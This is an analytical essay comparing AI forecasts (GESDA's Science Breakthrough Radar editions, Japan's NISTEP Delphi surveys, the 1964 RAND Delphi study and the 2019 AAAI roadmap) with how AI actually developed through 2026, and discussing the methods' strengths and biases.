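GESDA argues that the pace and cost of generating data hold back scientific discovery. AI could help by choosing the most informative experiments and replacing some of them with simulations. It could also find better abstractions, which are compact descriptions that make new data predictable. For example, an astronomer can work out a planet's positions from the six numbers that describe its orbit, instead of storing every recorded position. GESDA thinks that AI will be most useful to science if it learns compact descriptions like these instead of trying to reconstruct every detail.

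GESDA is more doubtful in its summary of the same edition. It warns that AI needs rich data, wastes resources on what a human scientist would recognise as dead ends, and produces plausible explanations that have no basis in reality. These warnings fit the five-year entry, which covers only data-rich fields, much better than the 25-year one. GESDA does not explain in the timelines how AI would overcome these faults between those two dates.

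### What changed from the 2024 edition

The 2024 edition divided AI into deeper machine learning, multimodal AI, intelligent devices and alternative AI. Multimodal AI works with several kinds of data at once, such as text, images and sound. Intelligent devices run AI models themselves, without sending data to a distant server. Alternative AI covers approaches other than today's deep learning.

Part of the 2024 edition was written in 2023, since GESDA dated the arrival of chatbots with the general public to "last year". The edition's horizons are therefore a little uncertain, but its five-year entries refer to about 2029.

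The table compares the projections in GESDA's *Multimodal AI* and GESDA's *Intelligent devices* with the 2026 edition.

| Projection | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up science | 25 years, by analysing very different kinds of data together | 5 years, in data-rich fields |
| AI automates a wide range of knowledge work | 5 years | No entry |
| AI produces images and long videos that people cannot tell from human work | 5 years | No entry |
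| AI grasps physical concepts | 10 years | Rudimentary world models at 5 years, deeper ones at 10 |
| Developers use synthetic data | 5 years, as a growing focus | 5 years, in widespread use |
| Training in simulation makes robots much cheaper, and their use expands massively | 10 years | Simulation at 5 years, but no entry on wider use |
| Almost every object around people contains AI | 25 years | No entry |
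| New abilities open a path to AGI | 10 years | No entry |

The projections for science changed the most between the 2024 and 2026 editions. The 2024 edition put AI's contribution to scientific inquiry in the last sentence of its 25-year entry on multimodal AI, though it expected breakthroughs in precision medicine at ten years. The 2026 edition gives science its own sub-field and projects that AI will begin to accelerate it within five years.

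GESDA dropped its projections about jobs and the creative industries. Its 2024 five-year projection for multimodal AI was titled "The knowledge industry is entirely disrupted". Nothing in the later timelines replaces it, although the introduction to the 2026 brief lists the future of work among GESDA's concerns. The omission fits GESDA's view that generative AI is mature and its effects are well known. But a labour ministry most needs to plan for large effects that are near and widely expected, so the 2026 edition is less useful to it than the 2024 one.

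In its 2024 projection about AGI, GESDA treated "in-context learning", the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, as a future advance, although researchers had documented it in language models in 2020. GESDA expected that training on more kinds of data might lead to this ability and a memory for past events within ten years, and so open a path to AGI.

The 2024 edition had no equivalent of the 2026 entries on aligned models and on ethics as a core part of AI research. It treated ethical concerns mainly as a reason interest in alternatives to deep learning might revive. The general tone also became firmer. An earlier edition of GESDA's *Quantum Revolution & Advanced AI* said AI "could prove disruptive" to societal norms, while the 2026 brief says AI is "poised to disrupt" them.

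GESDA had a new AI committee for the 2026 edition, so these differences don't show that experts changed their minds. A projection could move from 25 years to five because of two years of progress or because different people made the projections.

### The uncertain order of the 2024 entries on alternative AI

GESDA may have published two of the 2024 edition's entries on alternatives to deep learning in the wrong places. In *Alternative AI*, the five-year entry is titled "An entirely unpredictable era for AI achievement", while the 25-year entry, "Deep learning continues to dominate", contains no doubts. It would be odd for a committee to think AI was unpredictable in 2029 but predictable in 2049.

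The wording also suggests that the five-year and 25-year entries were swapped. The ten-year entry begins "Even at this timescale, the horizons are unclear", which reads most naturally if its writer had just described a longer horizon as unclear. The five-year entry ends with generally intelligent AI that has common sense, while the 25-year entry describes deep learning drawing resources away from its rivals, which was already happening in 2024. In the same edition, GESDA's 25-year projection for multimodal AI depends heavily on "the outcomes of the next few years".

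GESDA has misplaced text elsewhere on its site. In the overview of quantum technology and AI, the description under "Robotics and Embodied Intelligence" is about augmented reality. All this makes a swap likely, but no second copy of the alternative AI page has been found to confirm it.

The order of the entries affects any comparison with the 2026 edition. If the published order is correct, GESDA has kept AI with causal reasoning at five years. If the five-year and 25-year entries were swapped, GESDA has moved it from 25 years to five, as large a shift as the one in science. The ten-year entry is the same either way, so it is the safest evidence of what GESDA expected in 2024.

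### How GESDA's view of scaling changed

In that ten-year entry, GESDA described two possible outcomes without choosing between them. The scaling laws might "peter out", in which case developers would turn to hybrid systems that combine several AI techniques. Or larger models might acquire the missing abilities without special design, and interest in alternatives would fade.

The text of the 2024 edition was just as balanced. GESDA noted that the performance of transformers "scales reliably with model size", and that the largest models had abilities their developers had not trained them for. It also raised the possibility that the models were mostly memorising, since they did much worse in mathematics and logic. It reported that many researchers thought further scaling would reduce the remaining problems to a level acceptable in many applications.

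That edition named neurosymbolic, causal and Bayesian AI as alternatives to deep learning. Neurosymbolic AI combines statistical learning with explicit rules and structured knowledge, and Google DeepMind had used it to solve geometry problems as well as human experts. Causal AI is meant to represent cause and effect directly. Bayesian AI uses probability to track how uncertain a system should be and to update its beliefs as evidence comes in. GESDA added that none of them had matched the success of deep learning.

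By the 2026 edition, GESDA had become more critical of scaling. The edition's summary refers to a "growing consensus" that significant improvement will require new approaches, which the AI brief contrasts with "brute-force scaling". The brief describes transformers as powerful for predicting text and pixels but inadequate for the continuous, complex signals of the physical world. The five-year projection for generative AI includes new architectures that learn from less data, and the ten-year projection for foundations includes new representations that replace models based on correlation. The neurosymbolic and Bayesian approaches are no longer named, and causal reasoning is now central.

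GESDA still expects current designs to keep improving, and thinks existing systems have enough "latent power" to disrupt society without any new approach. But its timelines no longer include a scenario in which scaling succeeds by itself. GESDA cites no poll for the growing consensus it describes, although other organisations have polled AI researchers on the question. Readers in 2024 learned that experts disagreed and what would follow in each case, which was more useful than a single path with no indication of how many researchers expect it.

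### What remains of the 2021 edition

According to GESDA's *Co-Developing Accessible Advanced AI*, a record of a session at the launch summit, the first Radar divided AI into deeper machine learning, human-centred AI, next-level AI and interdisciplinary AI. That edition's five-year horizon ended in October 2026, but searches found no copy of its AI entries, so a full comparison with events is impossible. This also makes it hard to check GESDA's claim that the 2021 edition anticipated conversational AI.

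The SWI swissinfo.ch news report *Anticipating future technologies for humanity's well-being* gives one of the Radar's five-year projections, that AI "could uncover patterns in brain data that offer new insights into consciousness" by 2026. The closest development in GESDA's 2026 summary is that AI can turn brain activity into images and speech, which GESDA expects to improve understanding of thought, memory and action. Knowing how a brain stores a memory, however, does not explain why anyone has conscious experiences. Still, the projection's wording ("could", "new insights") is so loose that almost any result from a brain scanner would be consistent with it.

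The session speakers' predictions were easier to check. Rüdiger Urbanke, a computer scientist at EPFL, expected researchers to spend the next five to ten years exploiting neural networks and large amounts of data, and that "amazing things will happen". Half of that period has passed and he has been right so far, since most leading systems in 2026 are still neural networks trained on very large datasets.

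The organisers' forecast was less accurate. In their summary, they announced a "third wave" of AI that was about to give machines common sense and the ability to reason. Systems that reason through intermediate steps did arrive, but in October 2025 GESDA still wrote that today's AI has no "common sense" appreciation of cause and effect. By GESDA's own assessment, one of the two predicted abilities was therefore still missing four years later. Urbanke's remark was more modest and more specific, and it extended a trend that was already visible, which is usually a safer way to forecast five years ahead.

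### The 2026 edition after one year

Most of the 2026 entries are too recent or too vague to test. The 25-year entry on science can be tested, because two events in the autumn of 2026 seem at first to show it coming true early.

On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) in Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn research. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to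 *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the system was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's report, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

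The New York Times reported Anthropic's reply in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). The company said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

GESDA's 25-year entry combines several claims, which fare differently against these events.

| Part of the 25-year entry | OpenAI's manuscripts | Anthropic's enzyme finding |
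|---|---|---|
| AI generates theories autonomously | Partly: the model worked with little help, but on problems that people had set | Not shown: the agents found an object, not a theory, and their autonomy is in dispute |
| AI tests theories autonomously | Partly: a computer can check about 45% of the papers | No: the system's function was still unknown in early October |
| AI connects reasoning to physical experiments | No: mathematics needs none | No: the agents searched existing databases |
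| AI simulates virtual organisms | No | No |
| AI curates numerous disciplines | No | No |
| AI begins to contribute foundational principles | Unclear | No |

The predictions about mathematics are the difficult ones to judge. The line between a proof, which settles an existing question, and a theory, which introduces concepts that raise new ones, is not sharp. A hard proof often needs a new technique, and a technique that mathematicians use repeatedly can become a principle of the field. Whether any technique in the manuscripts does so will become clear only from how mathematicians use it in the coming years. GESDA's wording makes the test easier to pass, since AI systems need only "begin" to contribute such principles by 2050.

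Curating a discipline means deciding which questions are worth asking and which answers matter. OpenAI's model worked from a list of problems, so people had already made those decisions. The events of 2026 were therefore not progress toward this part of the projection, however many problems the model solved.

Mathematics is also missing from the AI brief's entries on science, whose examples are astronomy, genomics, virtual organisms and weather. In its separate highlights on mathematics, GESDA expected AI to "assist mathematicians in their work", and within a year a model was writing whole papers. The brief's reasoning helps explain the oversight. If the cost of data holds science back, the obvious places to look for progress are fields with plenty of data. Mathematics needs hardly any new data, and a computer can easily check a finished proof. GESDA's warning about dead ends also matters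 less there, because a model that fails on ten problems out of eleven wastes only computing time.

The results give little support to either side of the scaling debate. The 2024 edition listed mathematics and logic as weaknesses of large neural networks that might need new methods. Those weaknesses have shrunk dramatically, but OpenAI had not released the model, so outsiders could not tell whether its success came from scale, longer training on checked answers or a new design.

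Anthropic's finding fits the five-year entry on science much better than the 25-year one. Genomics is one of the two fields that GESDA names there, and agents that search DNA databases for a day are an example of "AI-driven automated analysis". Even if Mestre is right that his colleagues already had the result, the agents reached it in 21 hours, but how much credit they deserve for that speed depends on how closely people steered them. Finding out what the enzymes do is a separate task that requires experiments with real proteins and cells, which are limited by the pace of laboratory work.

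## Japan's Delphi surveys and the years they give for AI advances

Japan's government has surveyed its scientists by the Delphi method since 1971. The experts in a Delphi survey never meet, unlike the members of GESDA's committees. Each one answers a questionnaire alone, sees a summary of everyone's answers, and answers again. The organisers can then publish a year for each advance and show how far the experts disagreed about it.

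### How the method worked in 1964

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method to avoid the usual faults of committees, where people defer to persuasive speakers, follow the majority and dislike taking back what they have said in public. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe a year-long experiment with questions that reached up to 50 years ahead. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 35 who worked at RAND. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14.5 people answered each one.

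The work of the science panel shows the steps:

1. Members listed inventions that they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer merged the lists into 49 items.
2. For each item, members spread their probabilities over a series of time intervals. From these the researchers worked out the year in which each member thought the chance reached 50%. Someone who gave an invention a 40% chance by 1980 and a 70% chance by 1995, for instance, would reach 50% in about 1985.
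3. The researchers put these years in order and took the median, which has half of the answers on either side, and the quartiles, which cut off the earliest and latest quarters. For reliable weather forecasts the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.
4. They told the panel about the 10 items on which it largely agreed and invited objections. They sent 17 of the others back with the results so far, and asked members whose dates lay outside the main range to explain why.
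5. In the last round, members saw the majority view next to the minority's reasons and gave their final dates.

Gordon and Helmer often reworded items between rounds, which could affect the forecasts as much as the feedback did. The median forecast for widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 as the wording changed.

The automation panel's item on machine intelligence was loosely worded at first, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". The researchers then redefined it as a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, which gave a median of 1995 and quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. Some panel members may have changed their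 minds, but the question had also become easier because the machine no longer had to understand the test.

### What the 1964 panel expected of machines

The table gives seven of the automation panel's 25 items. Gordon and Helmer state exact medians for some of them. They show the rest in a chart ordered by median date, so the table gives each of those as the interval between the nearest items with a known year.

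| Advance | Median year (quartiles in brackets) |
|---|---|
| Automatic language translation with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 |
| Automation of office work and services that displaces a quarter of the workforce | Between 1974 and 1979 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making by management in industry and national planning | 1979 (1977–1997) |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | Between 1979 and 1990 |
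| Widespread use of robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | Between 1979 and 1990 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | 2010 (1985–2600) |

The panel predicted advances in storing and finding information well. It expected computers to look up legal texts by the late 1970s, and American lawyers could buy such a service from 1973. It expected progress on language far too early. Translation software that usually gets the grammar right became common only around 2016, roughly 40 years after the panel's date, when developers switched to neural networks. Robots that vacuum floors are common in 2026, but robots that collect refuse or do general housework are not.

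The IQ item is harder to judge. Leading AI models can now read and answer questions printed in English with diagrams, which is all that "comprehend" meant in the final wording. They reached that point in the 2020s, some 30 years after the median and well outside the quartiles. A score above 150 places a person ahead of all but about one in 2,300 people, but only if the test questions are new to that person. A model may have met the same questions, or very similar ones, in its training data. People can therefore still dispute when this item came true, even though it was the most carefully defined in the study.

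Gordon and Helmer also found that the experts disagreed more about more distant advances. The gap between the quartiles was, on average, about as long as the time from the survey to the median date, and the median lay about a third of the way along it. If the median was 25 years ahead, the middle half of the estimates would run from about 17 to 42 years ahead. Individual experts were also less certain about more distant advances. The date by which they felt 90% sure was typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50% date, so an expert who gave an advance an even chance of happening within 25 years would put the 90% date 45 years ahead.

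### Japan's surveys

The Japanese government has repeated its Delphi survey about every five years. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of the education and science ministry, has run it since the fifth round, according to the German foresight researcher Cuhls (2016). She considers the Japanese programme unique in the world. The first studies used only a Delphi survey, but NISTEP now adds horizon scanning, workshops on the futures people want, and scenarios.

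The eleventh survey covered 702 topics in seven fields and looked ahead to 2050. According to NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), a summary of the first results, 6,697 people answered the first questionnaire and 5,352 the second.

The twelfth survey is the latest with results. NISTEP set up committees for eight fields, which chose 836 topics in 71 sub-fields, looking ahead to 2055. It sent out the first questionnaire in June 2024 and invited only those who answered it to take part in the second, according to its appeal for respondents, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024). It published the Delphi results in May 2025, according to Kurogi's *第12回科学技術予測調査* (2025). An overall report followed in March 2026. More than 4,700 experts contributed.

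For each topic, NISTEP asks how important it is, how strong Japan is compared with other countries, when it will be realised, and what Japan should do first to bring it about. NISTEP converts the answers on importance into an index from 0 to 2. In the twelfth survey, recycling more battery materials scored highest, at 1.95, as the science journalist Koiwai (2026) reports in *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*. Of the other four topics in the top five, three concern floods or extreme weather, and one concerns protecting cars, infrastructure and connected devices against hackers.

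### How the answers become a year

In the eleventh survey, NISTEP asked for the dates of technical realisation, when researchers have the technology working, and social realisation, when people can use it. The time between them depends on cost, safety rules, public acceptance and demand. If NISTEP had asked for only one date, an engineer might have given the year a technology would work in the laboratory, and a hospital manager the year it would reach the ward. Separate dates also help the government choose a policy. It can fund research if a technology is years from working, but if the technology works and nobody can use it, the obstacle may be a law or a price.

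According to NISTEP's *「科学技術予測調査について」 参考資料* (2019), respondents could also answer that a topic "will not be realised" or that they did not know. It matters how a survey treats these answers. Suppose a survey asks 100 experts when a robot will be able to clear the table and wash up after any family meal.

| Answer | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20 |
| 2035 | 18 |
| 2040 | 17 |
| 2050 | 15 |
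| Will not be realised | 10 |
| Don't know | 20 |

If the organisers use only the 70 answers that contain a year, the median is 2035. If they also include the 10 sceptics and treat them as having chosen the latest possible date, the median is 2040. Gordon and Helmer included sceptics in this way, which is why some of their quartiles are "never". The 20 people who do not know do not affect either median, but their number is good evidence that the date is uncertain.

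Only 38 of the 100 experts expect the robot by 2035, but a reader who sees only that median year may think half of them do. The median is therefore much more informative when the organisers print the shares of "will not be realised" and "don't know" beside it. A near date deserves less trust when many experts doubt that the advance will happen.

### The AI topics

Kishimoto and Tomizawa of NISTEP searched the roughly 10,000 topics in the institute's database for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 122 (*生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, 2025).

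| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The search misses topics on robots or pattern recognition that do not use either term. Even so, the counts closely follow the popularity of AI. Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the first peak to the AI boom of the 1980s and the second to the boom that began around 2010. They note that committees choose the topics a few years before NISTEP publishes the results.

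The 2010 survey included no AI topics. Two years later, a neural network won an international image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current wave of AI. A committee that draws up its list when a field is out of favour leaves that field off, and respondents can't date an advance that is not on the questionnaire. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged this limit in 1964, when they wrote that such a study could narrow down the dates of foreseeable events but could not uncover spectacular surprises.

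Kishimoto and Tomizawa compare the topics by importance, not predicted year. Their scores are on a larger scale than the 0-to-2 index, and they treat 80 or more as high. The table gives their shortened wording of some AI and robotics topics.

| Topic | Importance score (survey) |
|---|---|
| Robots that work in space | 90 (1987), 82 (1992) |
| AI that imitates the brain's thought processes | 77 (1987), 69 (1992) |
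| Teaching AI with an experienced teacher's knowledge | 51 (1987), 46 (1992) |
| Conversational AI that offers hints for new ideas | 49 (1992), 46 (1997) |
| AI that understands speech and joins in a conversation | 72 (2015) |
| Robots that make up for the shortage of farm workers | 89 (2019) |
| General-purpose AI that matches or exceeds experts | 79 (2025) |
| AI that forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment or proof | 72 (2025) |

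Experts in the 1990s rated conversational AI that helps people find ideas as unimportant, giving it roughly half the score of a space robot. In 2026 more than a billion people use AI, many of them to find ideas. The scores measured importance and did not predict use, and the respondents may have been thinking of a limited program for factory designers, since the topic came from manufacturing. But a ministry that had used these scores to allocate research money would have passed over one of the most widely used products of the next 30 years.

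The 2025 topic on hypotheses, which the experts answered in the summer of 2024, has already been partly achieved. If "by experiment or proof" means that results in mathematics are enough, OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 would count. On a stricter reading, the AI must also come up with the hypothesis itself and test it in a laboratory, which OpenAI's model did not do. Two respondents with identical views about AI could have given dates many years apart because they read the topic differently.

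### How many topics came true

NISTEP has checked the results of its earlier surveys several times. *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary* (2005) had an appendix on the results of the first four surveys. In the ninth survey (2009–2010), NISTEP assessed the topics of the first five and found that about 70% had come true at least in part. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body that has run Delphi rounds for NISTEP under contract, broke down the results in *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), using assessments made about 20 years after each survey.

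| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1970) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

After 20 years, 10% of the topics in the fifth survey had come true in full, compared with 28% in the first. The institute concluded that the fifth survey had done worse, but with partial successes included, the share rose from 64% to 68%. Most of the 70% is therefore made up of partial successes, for which the assessor has to decide how much of an advance is enough. This category also favors vague wording the most, because a topic with several parts is unlikely to fail in all of them.

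The assessments show whether a topic came true, but not whether it did so on time. For the first survey, an advance that the experts expected in 1980 counts as a success even if it arrived in 1989. To test the predicted dates, NISTEP would have to record when each advance arrived and compare that year with the median and quartiles of the experts' answers. If the spread of those answers reflected the real uncertainty well, about half of the advances would arrive between the quartiles.

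Selection raises the success rate too, because committees choose topics they think are worth the country's attention, and few would propose something they expected to fail. The organisation that runs the surveys also judges their accuracy, with no outside reviewer to settle doubtful cases.

### Objections to the method

Critics of Delphi argue that the repeated rounds produce agreement rather than insight, because people who see that they are far from the median may move towards it just to avoid the discomfort of being the odd one out. The rounds do bring answers closer together. In the 1964 study, the final gap between the quartiles was typically five-eighths of the original. Gordon and Helmer accepted that the feedback exerted "anonymous social pressure", but thought it milder than that of a face-to-face meeting. They added that a dissenter can give reasons, which the others must then consider.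 They conceded that they had not asked for those reasons insistently enough, and had dropped some items too early.

Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, tested the effect of repeating a survey in Japan by asking the same people the same questions again. The median date moved for only about 20% of topics, usually to two or three years later. The spread of answers narrowed to around five years for about half of the topics. These changes were most common for distant advances and for dates of social use. Repetition thus changed the published years little but made the experts look more certain of them. Since the quartile range is the main sign of uncertainty in a Delphi survey, the first-round range is safer to use than the last. For the tenth survey itself, NISTEP chose to analyse the variety of opinions before they converged.

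About a fifth of those who answered the eleventh survey's first questionnaire did not answer the second. If those who disagreed with the majority were more likely to drop out, the range of answers would have narrowed even if nobody changed their mind.

Gordon and Helmer also admitted that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and that they had been wrong to ask for a date for things that happen gradually. They argued that precise questions read like legal documents and put respondents off, which is a fair point for a survey of 836 topics. Precision had another drawback in the IQ item, whose final version was easier to check but no longer covered what most people mean by intelligence.

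Recent events sway the experts' answers. In 2019, before the pandemic, they gave a light sensor that quickly detects infections an importance score of 1.00. When NISTEP asked again two years later, the sensor scored 1.44 and ranked sixth, as Koiwai reports. Kurogi, Yokoo and Koshiba (2021) report in *コロナ禍を経た科学技術の未来* that in the same follow-up, the experts gave earlier dates for near-term topics and later dates for distant ones. Nothing learned about the distant future in those two years would explain the later dates, which look more like the result of a change of mood.

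A published forecast can also change what happens. A panellist in 1964 objected that this made prediction circular. Gordon and Helmer answered that a forecast x is consistent if f(x) = x, where f(x) is the probability of an event after x has been published as its probability. Suppose that, with no forecast, Japanese farms would have a 60% chance of running short of workers by 2040, and that every warning prompts some spending on robots, so that f(x) = 0.6 − 0.2x. Publishing 60% would be wrong, because the real chance would fall to 48%. Publishing 50% would be right, because 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. So a forecaster can allow for the reaction only by knowing how strong it will be. NISTEP's respondents cannot know this, and the surveys are meant to provide evidence for the government's science plans. Cuhls describes how the government used earlier results in its "Innovation 25" strategy.

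She also asks whether the surveys are worth their "huge effort". *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the 1970s, argues that a forecast can be useful even when it is often inaccurate, if it helps planners to separate uncertainty that nobody can remove from uncertainty they could reduce by finding out more. A Delphi survey can do this if the organisers collect the experts' reasons. These can show whether experts disagree because they read a topic differently, which they can settle in a round or two, or because of a question they can't settle that way, such as whether deep learning will ever produce common sense.

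The last objection is that NISTEP's survey, like GESDA's, is unlikely to reach many of the people who build the leading AI models, most of whom work for American and Chinese companies. Of the respondents to the eleventh survey, 67.3% were academics, according to *科学技術の将来見通しに関するアンケート調査* (2023). The experts are mostly Japanese, and Japanese committees choose the topics for their importance to Japan. This suits a survey meant to inform Japanese policy, and it matters little for earthquakes or farming, where Japan has strong research, but it matters a great deal for AI. The website that published Koiwai's article reported in 2024 that Japan produced only 2% of the papers at the world's largest AI conference. The respondents' dates for technical advances in AI therefore rest largely on second-hand knowledge. They are better placed to judge how soon Japanese hospitals, farms and offices will adopt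 AI that others have built.

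## Roadmaps and panels written by AI researchers

AI researchers have also made projections about their own field. Unlike many of NISTEP's respondents, they know the technology first-hand, but they also have a stake in the field's future because their budgets depend on it. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) presents dated milestones up to 2040 and a plan for US government spending. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that helped produce the roadmap, published a panel report on trends and open problems, with a survey of its community.

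### How the 2019 roadmap came about

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which uses US National Science Foundation money to develop research agendas for computing, approached AAAI about a 20-year plan for AI. Yolanda Gil, AAAI's president, and Bart Selman, its president-elect, led the work. They held three two-day workshops between November 2018 and January 2019, with 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial organisations.

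Participants discussed what society might want from AI, such as cheaper health care, faster science and personalised education, and then the research each aim would need. For each topic they wrote a "stretch goal" for 2040 and milestones, usually at 5, 10 and 15 years. The workshop leaders edited the results. More than 500 people attended a town hall meeting on a preliminary version, and the organisers invited comments on a full draft before releasing the roadmap in August 2019.

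This gave the participants far more time than GESDA's two-to-four-hour workshops, and outsiders could object before publication. But like GESDA, the organisers collected no probabilities, so readers can't tell which milestones the 91 researchers thought likely and which they only hoped for.

Gil and Selman illustrate the goals with short stories. In one, a mosquito-borne disease spreads from the United States in the summer of 2031. AI systems direct experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories and propose a vaccine, and the outbreak is under control within days. The story shows which abilities the researchers wanted to combine, rather than predicting events in 2031.

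### Three research priorities

Gil and Selman's first priority was integrated intelligence, which means combining abilities such as language, planning and memory in one system. They thought this would require open knowledge repositories, which are public databases of facts that machines can use. They estimated that everyday cultural knowledge alone amounts to about a billion facts, far more than most reasoning programs of the time had worked with.

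Their second priority, meaningful interaction, covers AI that people can talk to, work with and trust. The third is self-aware learning. "Self-aware" here means that a system accurately estimates its own competence, not that it is conscious. Such a system could, for example, warn a doctor that a patient is unlike any in its training data. This priority also includes learning from few examples, adapting when the world changes, and robots.

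### Milestones that depended on funding

A roadmap is prescriptive, because its authors say what someone should pay for. Gil and Selman asked for a national AI infrastructure with four parts:

- shared datasets, software and places to test systems, open to all researchers
- series of research challenges, each building on the last
- national research centres, each with about 100 faculty members, 200 AI engineers and 500 students, on funding that would last at least a decade
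- laboratories in working settings, such as "AI-ready" hospitals, homes and schools, each with about 50 permanent AI researchers

They also asked for new training programmes at every level of education, and for existing research grants to continue.

Gil and Selman's milestones depend on this funding. They write that AI will communicate naturally with a wide range of people in 20 years "if research is properly supported". The US government has never funded research on the scale they wanted. The National Science Foundation has funded National AI Research Institutes since 2020, typically with about $20 million each over five years. At an average of $100,000 per person, the 800 people in one of the proposed centres would cost $80 million a year, about 20 times an institute's yearly funding.

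This makes the roadmap hard to test. If a milestone is not reached, the roadmap's supporters can reply that the government never met the condition. If a milestone is reached anyway, the proposed programme was not necessary for it, though the programme might have brought it sooner.

The document's purpose also affected its contents. Every topic the researchers wanted funded has a series of milestones leading to success, and none has a point at which to abandon the work. Some milestones are products of the programme, such as the adoption within ten years of common standards for recording where scientific data came from. Others describe how people ought to behave. For example, AI systems were to "follow ethical guidelines when knowingly attempting to persuade users" within five years. A forecaster would have estimated how likely companies were to build systems that don't follow such guidelines.

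### The milestones and what had happened by December 2026

The table gives a selection of the milestones, with years counted from 2019.

| Milestone | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extended conversation about a single topic | 2024 | Arrived with chatbots in 2022 |
| Better ways of learning from few or no examples | 2024 | Arrived in 2020 with large language models |
| Robots that learn from demonstrations by non-experts in everyday settings | 2024 | Laboratory work and trials, not ordinary use |
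| AI that reads and analyses scientific papers, using causal models at the level of high-school science | 2029 | AI does the reading and analysis, but without the explicit causal models |
| AI that reliably identifies factual and fraudulent claims in a conversation | 2029 | Not arrived |
| Robots that handle unfamiliar objects, cloth and liquids, and work safely around people in homes | 2029 | Not arrived |
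| Conversation that changes subject and returns to earlier exchanges | 2034 | Arrived about ten years early |
| A system that reads a textbook, works the exercises and writes new teaching material | 2034 | Arrived about ten years early |
| AI that discovers causal models good enough for a scientific journal | 2039 | Not shown: the mathematical results of 2026 are proofs |

The researchers were much too cautious about language, and they got the order of progress wrong. They thought robotics would probably be the first field to find good internal representations of the world, by having robots practise in simulation. They expected conversational systems to follow by 2029, and the textbook reader to build on both by 2034. The textbook reader came first, and robots are still behind.

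Large language models account for most of the difference. Developers trained them on text that includes textbooks, worked exercises and conversations. To predict the next line of a worked solution well, a model has to learn something of the method. Further training on human ratings then made the models useful in conversation. None of this required a repository of a billion facts or experience in the physical world.

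The transformer, the architecture behind large language models, was already two years old in 2019, and OpenAI released GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after the roadmap's last workshop. Gil and Selman mention attention, the transformer's central mechanism, but their example of its promise is predicting traffic congestion. Ray Perrault, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI who contributed to the roadmap, later said that the recent pace of change "isn't something we could have anticipated", according to SRI.

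The idea of open knowledge repositories had some success. Many chatbots now search for relevant documents before they answer, which improves their accuracy. But these are ordinary web pages and files, which the models can read without anyone first converting them into machine-readable facts.

The researchers were also confident that AI would still be "far from having general intelligent capabilities" after 20 years, in 2039. Whether this proves true depends on what one means by general intelligence. With 13 years left, the prediction already looks doubtful for office work and programming, though it is still reasonable for a robot working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

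Gil and Selman's view of who would make the advances has also held up poorly. They wrote that industry was "largely driven by practical, near-term solutions" and that neither universities nor companies could solve the next generation of problems alone. Companies produced the leading language models, mostly by spending far more than any university could. University research did supply many of the underlying ideas, which is consistent with a weaker version of the claim.

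### A study that mostly avoids dates

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, appoints a new panel every five years to answer the same questions about the state of AI and its effects. The 2016 panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, uses 2030 mainly as a setting for describing how AI might change a typical North American city.

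AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?* (2021) covers advances from the previous five years. It notes that optimistic predictions from five years earlier about fully autonomous driving "have failed to materialize", which gave the panel good reason to be careful about dates. Driverless taxis operated in a few places with easy conditions, such as Phoenix, Arizona.

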